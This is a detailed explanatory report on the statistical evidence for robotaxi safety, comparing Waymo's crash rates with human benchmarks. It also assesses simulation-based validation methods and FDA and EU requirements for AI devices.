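News and federal reports describe three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos:

- On 19 January 2025, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a high-speed collision in San Francisco, which Hastings and Hastings' *waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a law firm's page, places at Sixth and Harrison streets.
- On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off. The Waymo was empty, according to the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.
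- On 7 August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

None of these accounts describes the Waymo as starting the crash. But it would be unfair to exclude the crashes for that reason without also excluding the fatal crashes that human drivers didn't cause.

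The first two fatal crashes happened within the period and cities that Waymo's 271 million miles cover. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at Berkeley. He divided the 127 million miles that Waymo had driven by then by the two crashes, which gives one fatal crash per 64 million miles. American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo seems to do worse.

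But this calculation mixes deaths with cars involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two cars. The number of cars involved in fatal crashes per mile is therefore higher than the number of deaths per mile. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is one per 45 million miles, or 2.2 per 100 million.

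At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles and six over 271 million. Waymo was in two. Based on its count of serious crashes, it could have been in at most one more, unless the count omits some crashes because there was no police report. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over 271 million miles about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, but the evidence doesn't meet the usual 95% confidence standard.

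The choice of human rate makes a large difference to how far Waymo still has to drive:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for a fleet that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. By that measure, Waymo could soon show a reduction if it has few further fatal crashes. A company that rechecks its record every few million miles has more than a 5% chance of passing by luck at some point. Waymo says it reports an outcome only once an earlier calculation shows that it has enough miles, and it does not yet report deaths separately.

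Zipper reports that Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, that distance would be enough to detect a reduction in deaths of about 40%. Waymo was driving roughly 4 million miles a week in spring 2026. At that rate, it would reach 2 billion miles in about eight years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

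### An independent check

Most published comparisons come from Waymo or its partners. In July, IIHS published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, but the mileage figures still come from Waymo.

The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies report a larger share of their crashes than ordinary drivers do. Federal rules then required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers often don't report real crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

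Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter because they were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a human was driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

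| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall human rate is weighted toward cities where people drive more, but using Waymo's mix of cities lowers the overall reduction only to about 67%.

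Waymo had only two reportable crashes in Austin, over about 555,000 miles according to Collision Repair Mag, which is too little data to tell whether the city is the exception it appears to be. Waymo's true crash rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The study also found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this shows very little, because human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance.

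Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues tried to be cautious by counting every "maybe" as reportable. They also checked their decisions by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal records, and found them in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they did not.

#### Which crashes are different?

Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes instead. This comparison requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports crashes to the federal government. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes.

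Under every definition of a reportable crash, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, with a ratio of 0.23 to 0.46. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes, with a ratio of 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was also far more likely to be in front.

These are shares of crashes, so they can't show whether a company's cars crash less often. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes because it has many of another type. But the findings fit those of Waymo and IIHS, which show large reductions in the rates of the same kinds of crash.

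Jang also found a problem with relying on companies' own crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The language model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of these, apparently because it followed the company's wording. To avoid this bias, Jang used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

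### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo and IIHS report similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but use very different estimates of how often human drivers have such crashes.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate used by IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
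| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Overall | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

Part of the gap comes from underreporting. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, which raises its estimate of their crash rate by nearly half. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS uses whole urban areas. This probably explains much of the fivefold difference in San Francisco.

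Without the correction for underreporting, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. A much harsher test compares Waymo's injury rate, which includes every alleged injury, even minor ones, with IIHS's human rate, which includes only injuries that the police recorded. That comparison is unfair to Waymo and uses data from different years, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower overall and 47% lower in San Francisco. The size of the reduction is therefore much less certain than the fact that there is one.

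#### Drunk drivers, empty cars and slow streets

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and that it is also reasonable to compare the car with a careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

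To match Waymo, a careful driver would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of the average. The choice between careful and average drivers as the benchmark matters more for deaths. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than they are.

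Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap.

Judging by Jang's figures, Waymo's injury crashes might have been about 1.6 times as common if every car had carried someone. The reduction in injury crashes would then be around 72%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only a small part of the improvement.

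The objection about roads is harder to answer. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo and IIHS both leave freeways out of the human data, but that still includes fast suburban roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. (The limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes.)

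Crashes in slower traffic cause fewer serious injuries, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes may partly reflect which streets Waymo's cars drove on. Waymo's weighting by location corrects for some of this. The cars may also have driven more at night, when human crash rates are higher, since 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates by speed limit or lighting because they had no mileage data broken down by either.

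### New software and old miles

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo says it tests and reviews every major update before release. Its fleet has also grown so quickly that recent miles make up most of the total.

Restarting the mile count for each new software version would be practical for some outcomes but not others. In a week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, while Waymo has had about three. A new version as dangerous as human drivers could be detected within a week or two. One that doubled Waymo's injury crash rate would take about a month to detect.

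Serious crashes are much too rare to use for detecting a decline in a driverless fleet's safety. Waymo has had about one per 90 million miles, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly a billion miles, or close to five years at the fleet's pace. Waymo would have changed the software many times by then. Because a safer fleet has fewer crashes, it is harder to notice when its safety gets worse.

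Insurers face the same problem when they set prices. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes combining data from each city and software version with data from the others. In an analysis of 116 million Waymo miles, a city's own record received only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its crash rate. This approach makes better use of the data, but it works only if the cities and versions are similar.

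The record also reflects help from remote staff, who advise the cars in unusual situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says companies should disclose how much the staff do. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its programme met industry standards. The crash rates are for cars with this support, so they might not hold if each employee had to support many more cars.

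### Harm that crash rates miss

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a cyclist hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
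| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

The descriptions come from Waymo, but the other studies found the same pattern. When a Waymo car made a mistake, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell over 15 feet. Two people in the truck had back pain.

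Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this because nothing touched the Waymo. The company explains that police data don't count untouched vehicles either, so counting them only for Waymo would make its rate look too high. That is a sound way to compare rates, but the 82% reduction doesn't account for some of the harm that badly placed robotaxis cause.

Other failures cause no crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. The same month, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. A car can pass many stopped buses without hitting a child, so the crash rate may not change until long after the behaviour has become dangerous. To detect the problem sooner, a regulator would have to count the illegal passes.

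### Tesla's ten million miles

Tesla's robotaxi total of 10 million autonomous miles may include supervised driving, so it can't yet be used to calculate a crash rate.

A driverless car's crash rate should count only the miles it drove unsupervised. Suppose a company has had five injury crashes with no one supervising the car. If its cars have driven 10 million miles in total, dividing by all of them gives 0.5 crashes per million miles, 87% below the human rate that Waymo uses. But if only 2 million of those miles were unsupervised, the rate is 2.5 per million, which is 34% below the human rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

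Even 10 million unsupervised miles would show little about severe crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about two crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, so a driverless fleet no safer than they are would have about a 12% chance of having none. Over 2 million miles, that chance would be about two-thirds.

Tesla's crash count is also hard to interpret. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI. But the company redacts nearly all the important details from its federal reports, including the description of what happened, so outsiders can't repeat the IIHS analysis for Tesla even if it publishes its unsupervised mileage.

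The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, over twice as many as IIHS had for Waymo. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so Apollo Go's crash rate can't be calculated from official figures.

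## Can simulation and earlier evidence stand in for road miles?

Simulation and earlier evidence can replace some road miles, but neither can yet show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Both depend on assumptions about rare events, and there are too few real examples of those events to check the assumptions well.

Simulated miles cost little and injure nobody. But if a simulator faithfully copies ordinary traffic, dangerous situations are as rare in it as on the road. A car that averages one fatal crash per 100 million real miles would have the same average in simulation.

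### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way around this. Testers make dangerous events much more common in the simulator than on real roads, then count each crash as a small fraction of a crash. The estimate from n tests is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of yᵢ × wᵢ, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here yᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test's events on real roads, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulator.

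Suppose a car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in sharply. Sharp cut-ins happen once in 100,000 miles, and 2% of them cause a crash, so the car averages one crash per 5 million miles. Testers set the simulator to produce a sharp cut-in every ten miles, which is 10,000 times as often, so each simulated crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. In 10,000 simulated miles, they can expect 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. The weighted total is 0.002 crashes in 10,000 miles, or one per 5 million. Ordinary traffic would take 100 million miles to produce 20 crashes.

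A wrong weight makes the estimated crash rate wrong by the same factor. If sharp cut-ins really happen once in 20,000 miles, the car crashes once per million miles, but the testers will report one crash per 5 million. Simulating more miles only makes them more confident in the wrong number. The errors multiply in longer encounters, because the weight is a product of one ratio for each step. If an encounter involves three risky moves, each twice as common on real roads as the testers assumed, its weight will be eight times too small.

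The estimate can also miss crashes that the testers didn't think to make more common. Suppose the same car also crashes once per million miles in ordinary traffic, with no cut-in. A test of 10,000 miles has about a 1% chance of including such a crash. The other 99% of tests will give an estimate of about a sixth of the true crash rate. The method is still correct on average, because the remaining 1% of tests give estimates that are far too high, but someone who runs only one test will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

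### Traffic trained to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to select when to raise the chance that a simulated car near the test vehicle would make a risky move. Most of the time, the simulated cars drove normally.

To get around the curse of rarity, the researchers removed uneventful moments from the network's training data and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment in which the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data failed to learn.

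The basic test used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drives per crash | 6.3 million | 312 |
| Drives needed to measure the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the test was only about 2,100 times as fast because it needed about 290 crashes, rather than about 30, to reach the same precision. It probably needed more because the crashes had very different weights, so a few with large weights could shift the estimate.

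The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many.

One version of the training method made crashes steadily more common but underestimated the crash rate, so a simulator that produces many crashes doesn't necessarily measure risk well.

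Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because the estimates match the results of ordinary simulated traffic on average. If the simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, the estimates and those results will be wrong in the same way. The simulation also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it did not measure the effect of fog or a badly placed traffic cone.

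### TeraSim

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator, built by researchers from the same University of Michigan group, that can also add construction zones, cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers used it to test the planning software in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They ran about 6,000 episodes over 936 hours on several cloud computers. They estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison.

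This was an easy case for the method because the software crashed once every 240 miles. About 2,400 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced ten crashes, enough to show that the software was far from ready. Measuring the crash rate of a car about as safe as a human driver is much harder.

The test also gave the planner the exact positions of everything around it, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by the car failing to detect something. The complete system could crash more often than estimated.

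TeraSim is more convincing as a way to find faults. In one run, a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a stop, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind hit it. A developer can fix a fault like this without knowing exactly how often it would happen on real roads, so errors in the weights matter much less.

### A driving test for software

Scenario tests put a car through a fixed list of situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Driver Licensing Test with 14 such situations, followed by a test in TeraSim's simulated traffic to estimate the crash rate.

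The cut-in scenario is based on 11,701 cut-ins collected from recorded driving. The designers calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible case and compared this with how hard people brake. They left out trivial or impossible cases and chose more of the difficult ones. The car attempts each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once in any scenario.

Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. These are some of its results:

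| Situation | Cases | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |

A developer can tell from these results what to fix, but not from an overall crash rate. In the traffic test, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. That multiple is half the one in *TeraSim*, partly because Liu and colleagues used a higher human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86.

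The 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes on the kind of urban roads where the car was meant to drive, but a car that passed them all would not necessarily avoid that share of crashes. It could still fail in cases between those tested. A driverless car can also cause crashes of kinds that are rare among human drivers, as with the Waymo that stopped on a freeway after a routing error.

Scenario tests also can't provide a crash rate by themselves, because

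crash rate = the sum, over all situations, of (how often the situation occurs) × (chance of a crash in it).

A scenario test helps estimate the chance of a crash in a given situation, but not how often that situation occurs. That frequency depends partly on the car, since one that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will face more cut-ins. Test results also depend on which cases are chosen. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 on a track in ten cases from two scenarios, and it passed them all. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

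### Validating the simulator

Testers need to know that a simulator models fatal crashes accurately before they can trust its estimate of them. Checking this directly requires real fatal crashes, and testers would need the simulator much less if their fleet had driven far enough to have many.

One reply is to check the simulator against more common events. Liu and colleagues report that simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had used those data to set how often simulated drivers overlook things. It also provides little evidence about how people behave around a driverless car.

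*Sim2Val* (2025) describes a better use of common events. The researchers took real events from road tests, such as intersections and stops, and simulated each one from its first two seconds. They could then use the matched pairs to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimate = real average + b × (average of all simulations − average of the matched simulations).

The number of real events needed depends on how closely the real and simulated results correlate. A constant error, such as the simulator placing the car 10 centimetres too far left every time, cancels out. If the correlation is r and simulations are plentiful, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² of its original value. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real events needed by about 80%, while a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%.

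This answers the objection well for outcomes that happen on every drive. The researchers measured how well the car kept to its lane and how close it came to other road users. The method helps little with deaths, because a fleet has hardly any real deaths to match with simulated ones.

#### Reconstructing crashes

Testers can also recreate real crashes in the simulator and check whether it produces the same result. If Waymo reconstructed its 80 airbag crashes and the simulator reproduced all of them, the zero-failure rule would suggest that it misses fewer than about 4% of such crashes. The simulator could still produce crashes that would never happen on a real road.

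Reconstruction is harder when the crash was prevented. If a safety system brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that testers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and that the result depends on the model they use.

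The simplest simulations replay a recording, so the other cars can't react to the car being tested. If it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind may drive into it. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports far fewer of these "ghost" collisions with a simulator learned from data than with replay.

#### Testing the parts

Another approach is to split a rare failure into more common steps and test each separately. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses an emergency brake that activates for no reason. For this to happen, the system must first wrongly predict a collision and then decide to brake.

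Suppose the target is fewer than one false activation per 10 million miles. A direct test would take about 30 million miles by the zero-failure rule. Instead, the testers could show that false predictions occur less than once in 10,000 miles and that fewer than one in 1,000 of them leads to braking. With 97.5% confidence in each result, they would have at least 95% confidence in both. If neither test produced a failure, the first would take about 37,000 miles and the second about 3,700 false predictions.

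But at one false prediction per 10,000 miles, collecting 3,700 of them takes 37 million miles, more than the direct test. The method saves driving only if the false predictions come from a source other than new driving, such as recordings made by older vehicles. The testers then have to show that the recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as new driving would.

### Simulators learned from video

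Some newer simulators, which developers call world models, use a model trained on huge amounts of video to generate what the car's cameras would see. Waymo (2026) announced one in February that produces both camera and laser images. It can show a tornado or an elephant on the road, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route. The announcement gives no figures for how well the simulations match real driving.

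Realistic images are weak evidence that a world model is accurate. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two public driving models, Vista and Epona, by giving each commands for particular manoeuvres.

| | Vista | Epona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video quality score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that showed the right manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
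| Time that the average error stayed within half a lane's width | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Vista made better videos but was worse at following commands. If a car brakes and the simulated view carries on as if it hadn't, the test can't show whether braking would have prevented a crash. World models learn mostly from recordings of people driving, which contain few examples of the strange things that faulty software might do, so they are likely to be least reliable when the tested car behaves most unusually.

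Oefinger and colleagues want developers to show that a world model responds correctly to commands, to state the conditions in which it works, and to distinguish the model's failures from the car's. At the highest of their five levels, developers also have to show that good results in the simulator predict good results on the road.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* provides some evidence of this last kind. The November 2026 paper compared six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in a world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both kinds of test for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. But with only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. A simulator can also rank versions correctly and still get their crash rates badly wrong.

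*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked a smaller part of the problem by giving a driving system both real images and simulated versions of them. The system made the same decision to stop or go for 99.0% of the images, and its planned position four seconds ahead typically differed by 15 centimetres. This suggests that the image processing is accurate, but the test can't validate invented scenes that have no real counterpart.

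### Counting earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything an assessor knew about a car before its first road test. Conservative Bayesian inference includes some of that knowledge. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible death rate. Few people could justify that much detail, and because deaths are so rare, the details can determine the answer. In the conservative version, the assessor makes a more limited claim, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with the claim and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

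With no deaths, the least favourable case puts the remaining 10% on cars just slightly worse than human drivers, because these are the hardest to tell from acceptable ones. The number of miles needed is then

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε),

where θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing, c the confidence they want to reach, p the human death rate and ε the much lower rate in their claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used the same human rate as Kalra and Paddock, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They published the figures for 10% and 90% below, and the others follow from the formula.

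| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles, and an assessor who starts out 50% confident that the car is safe needs almost as many. To raise that confidence to 95%, a record without failures has to make the car 19 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. The zero-failure rule sets almost the same standard, since it requires that an unsafe car have only a 1 in 20 chance of such a record.

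Even 90% is a demanding starting point. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come partly from a simple backup system that stops the car safely, because engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network. Simulation could also contribute, if the assessor trusts it. But Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and a fleet 100 times safer than human drivers would have only about a one in 600 chance of being in two or more over that distance. Waymo's cars may not have caused either crash, but an assessor should be wary of assuming a hundredfold improvement in advance.

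A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed. By the same method, an assessor who began 90% confident that the car was extremely safe would need about 1.56 billion miles with one death, compared with 435 million by the standard calculation. An extremely safe car would be very unlikely to kill anyone so soon, so the death is strong evidence that the assessor was wrong.

The method can also carry evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor began with 90% confidence in it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which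 1,000 successful tests in the old conditions replaced only about 120 in the new ones.

Past records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail either by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the records count failures without distinguishing the two kinds, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still be dangerously overconfident.

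Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical about using earlier evidence. They point out that no standard way exists to turn expert knowledge into a starting probability, and that small software changes can greatly alter how a system behaves. Until there is a standard, they recommend starting with no preference for any failure rate, which leads back to the zero-failure rule. They also reviewed ways to shorten road tests, including simulation and scenario tests, and found none that could fully replace road testing.

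## What evidence do regulators and safety standards ask for?

Regulators rarely set a single required accuracy for medical or driving systems. More often, developers have to show that their system matches an existing device or a good human driver, or argue from evidence that it is safe enough for a stated use. The few fixed numerical requirements mostly apply to narrow tasks or set minimum amounts of testing.

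### Three routes through the FDA

A manufacturer usually brings an AI device to the US market by one of three routes.

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one, for the same intended use |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any written for that kind of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
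| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices | Scientific evidence, usually including a clinical trial, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

None of these routes has a general minimum for sensitivity or specificity. The FDA weighs each device's benefits against its risks, and the 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity that IDx-DR had to beat were goals for one trial.

The 510(k) route requires a comparison with an older device, so that device's performance becomes the standard. Suppose the older device has a sensitivity of 90% and the FDA accepts a new one up to five percentage points worse. The developer then has to show that the new device's sensitivity is above 85%, which takes 363 diseased patients if its true sensitivity is also 90%.

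Small losses can add up, because each new device can serve as the comparison for the next. If the first device finds 90% of cases and each of the next five is two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the last will find 80%, even though each new device was within the margin.

The FDA sometimes sets numerical requirements through its De Novo route. When it accepts a new kind of device, it can write rules called special controls, which later devices of that kind must also meet. One set of these rules covers continuous glucose monitors that send their readings to other devices, such as automatic insulin pumps. When blood sugar is low, more than 85% of readings must fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a laboratory measurement. Across the whole range, more than 87% must fall within 20% of the laboratory measurement. The manufacturer has to show both with 95% confidence.

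A fixed number works well here because a laboratory can check every reading and a pump must be able to rely on any approved monitor. A required sensitivity for cancer detection would be much harder to write because the same program would score differently on large and small tumours, so a developer could pass by testing it on easy cases.

Most special controls for AI software specify the kinds of testing needed rather than a required score. The FDA continues to add rules by type of device. Blankenship (2026) reported in September 2026, in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, that the agency had put software of this type in Class II, its middle risk class, with rules for future products.

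#### Guidance for AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software describes how to collect and report evidence but sets no general pass mark. Finalising it is now a top priority for the FDA, which had placed it in the second tier of an earlier list.

FDA has finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test them, and what risks they could create. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the agency can review a plan under any of the three routes. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

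A plan can therefore set a required accuracy for one device. For example, a manufacturer might promise to release a retrained version only if its sensitivity is at least 88% on a specified test. The manufacturer proposes that number, and the FDA decides whether to accept it. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

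A single score is even less useful for generative AI, because a program that writes free text can be wrong in many ways. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after release. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering assessing a device's competencies. The discussion paper also sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, an idea that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports. It would make sense to require more evidence for a program that orders a drug than for one that explains a leaflet. Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

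### Medical AI in the European Union

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must decide how much clinical evidence its device needs and justify that amount. An independent organisation called a notified body checks the justification for all but the lowest-risk software.

The required scrutiny depends on the harm a wrong answer could do, so two equally accurate programs can need very different evidence. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a bad decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

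The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Two of its articles bear directly on data:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also assess whether it has enough suitable data, look for biases and identify gaps.
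- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The developer must state the accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use.

Neither article sets a required number of training examples or a minimum score. This leaves a lot to the judgment of developers and notified bodies, but a single number could hardly suit both a program that sorts X-rays and one that plans radiotherapy.

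An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so developers of medical devices still have to provide clinical evidence.

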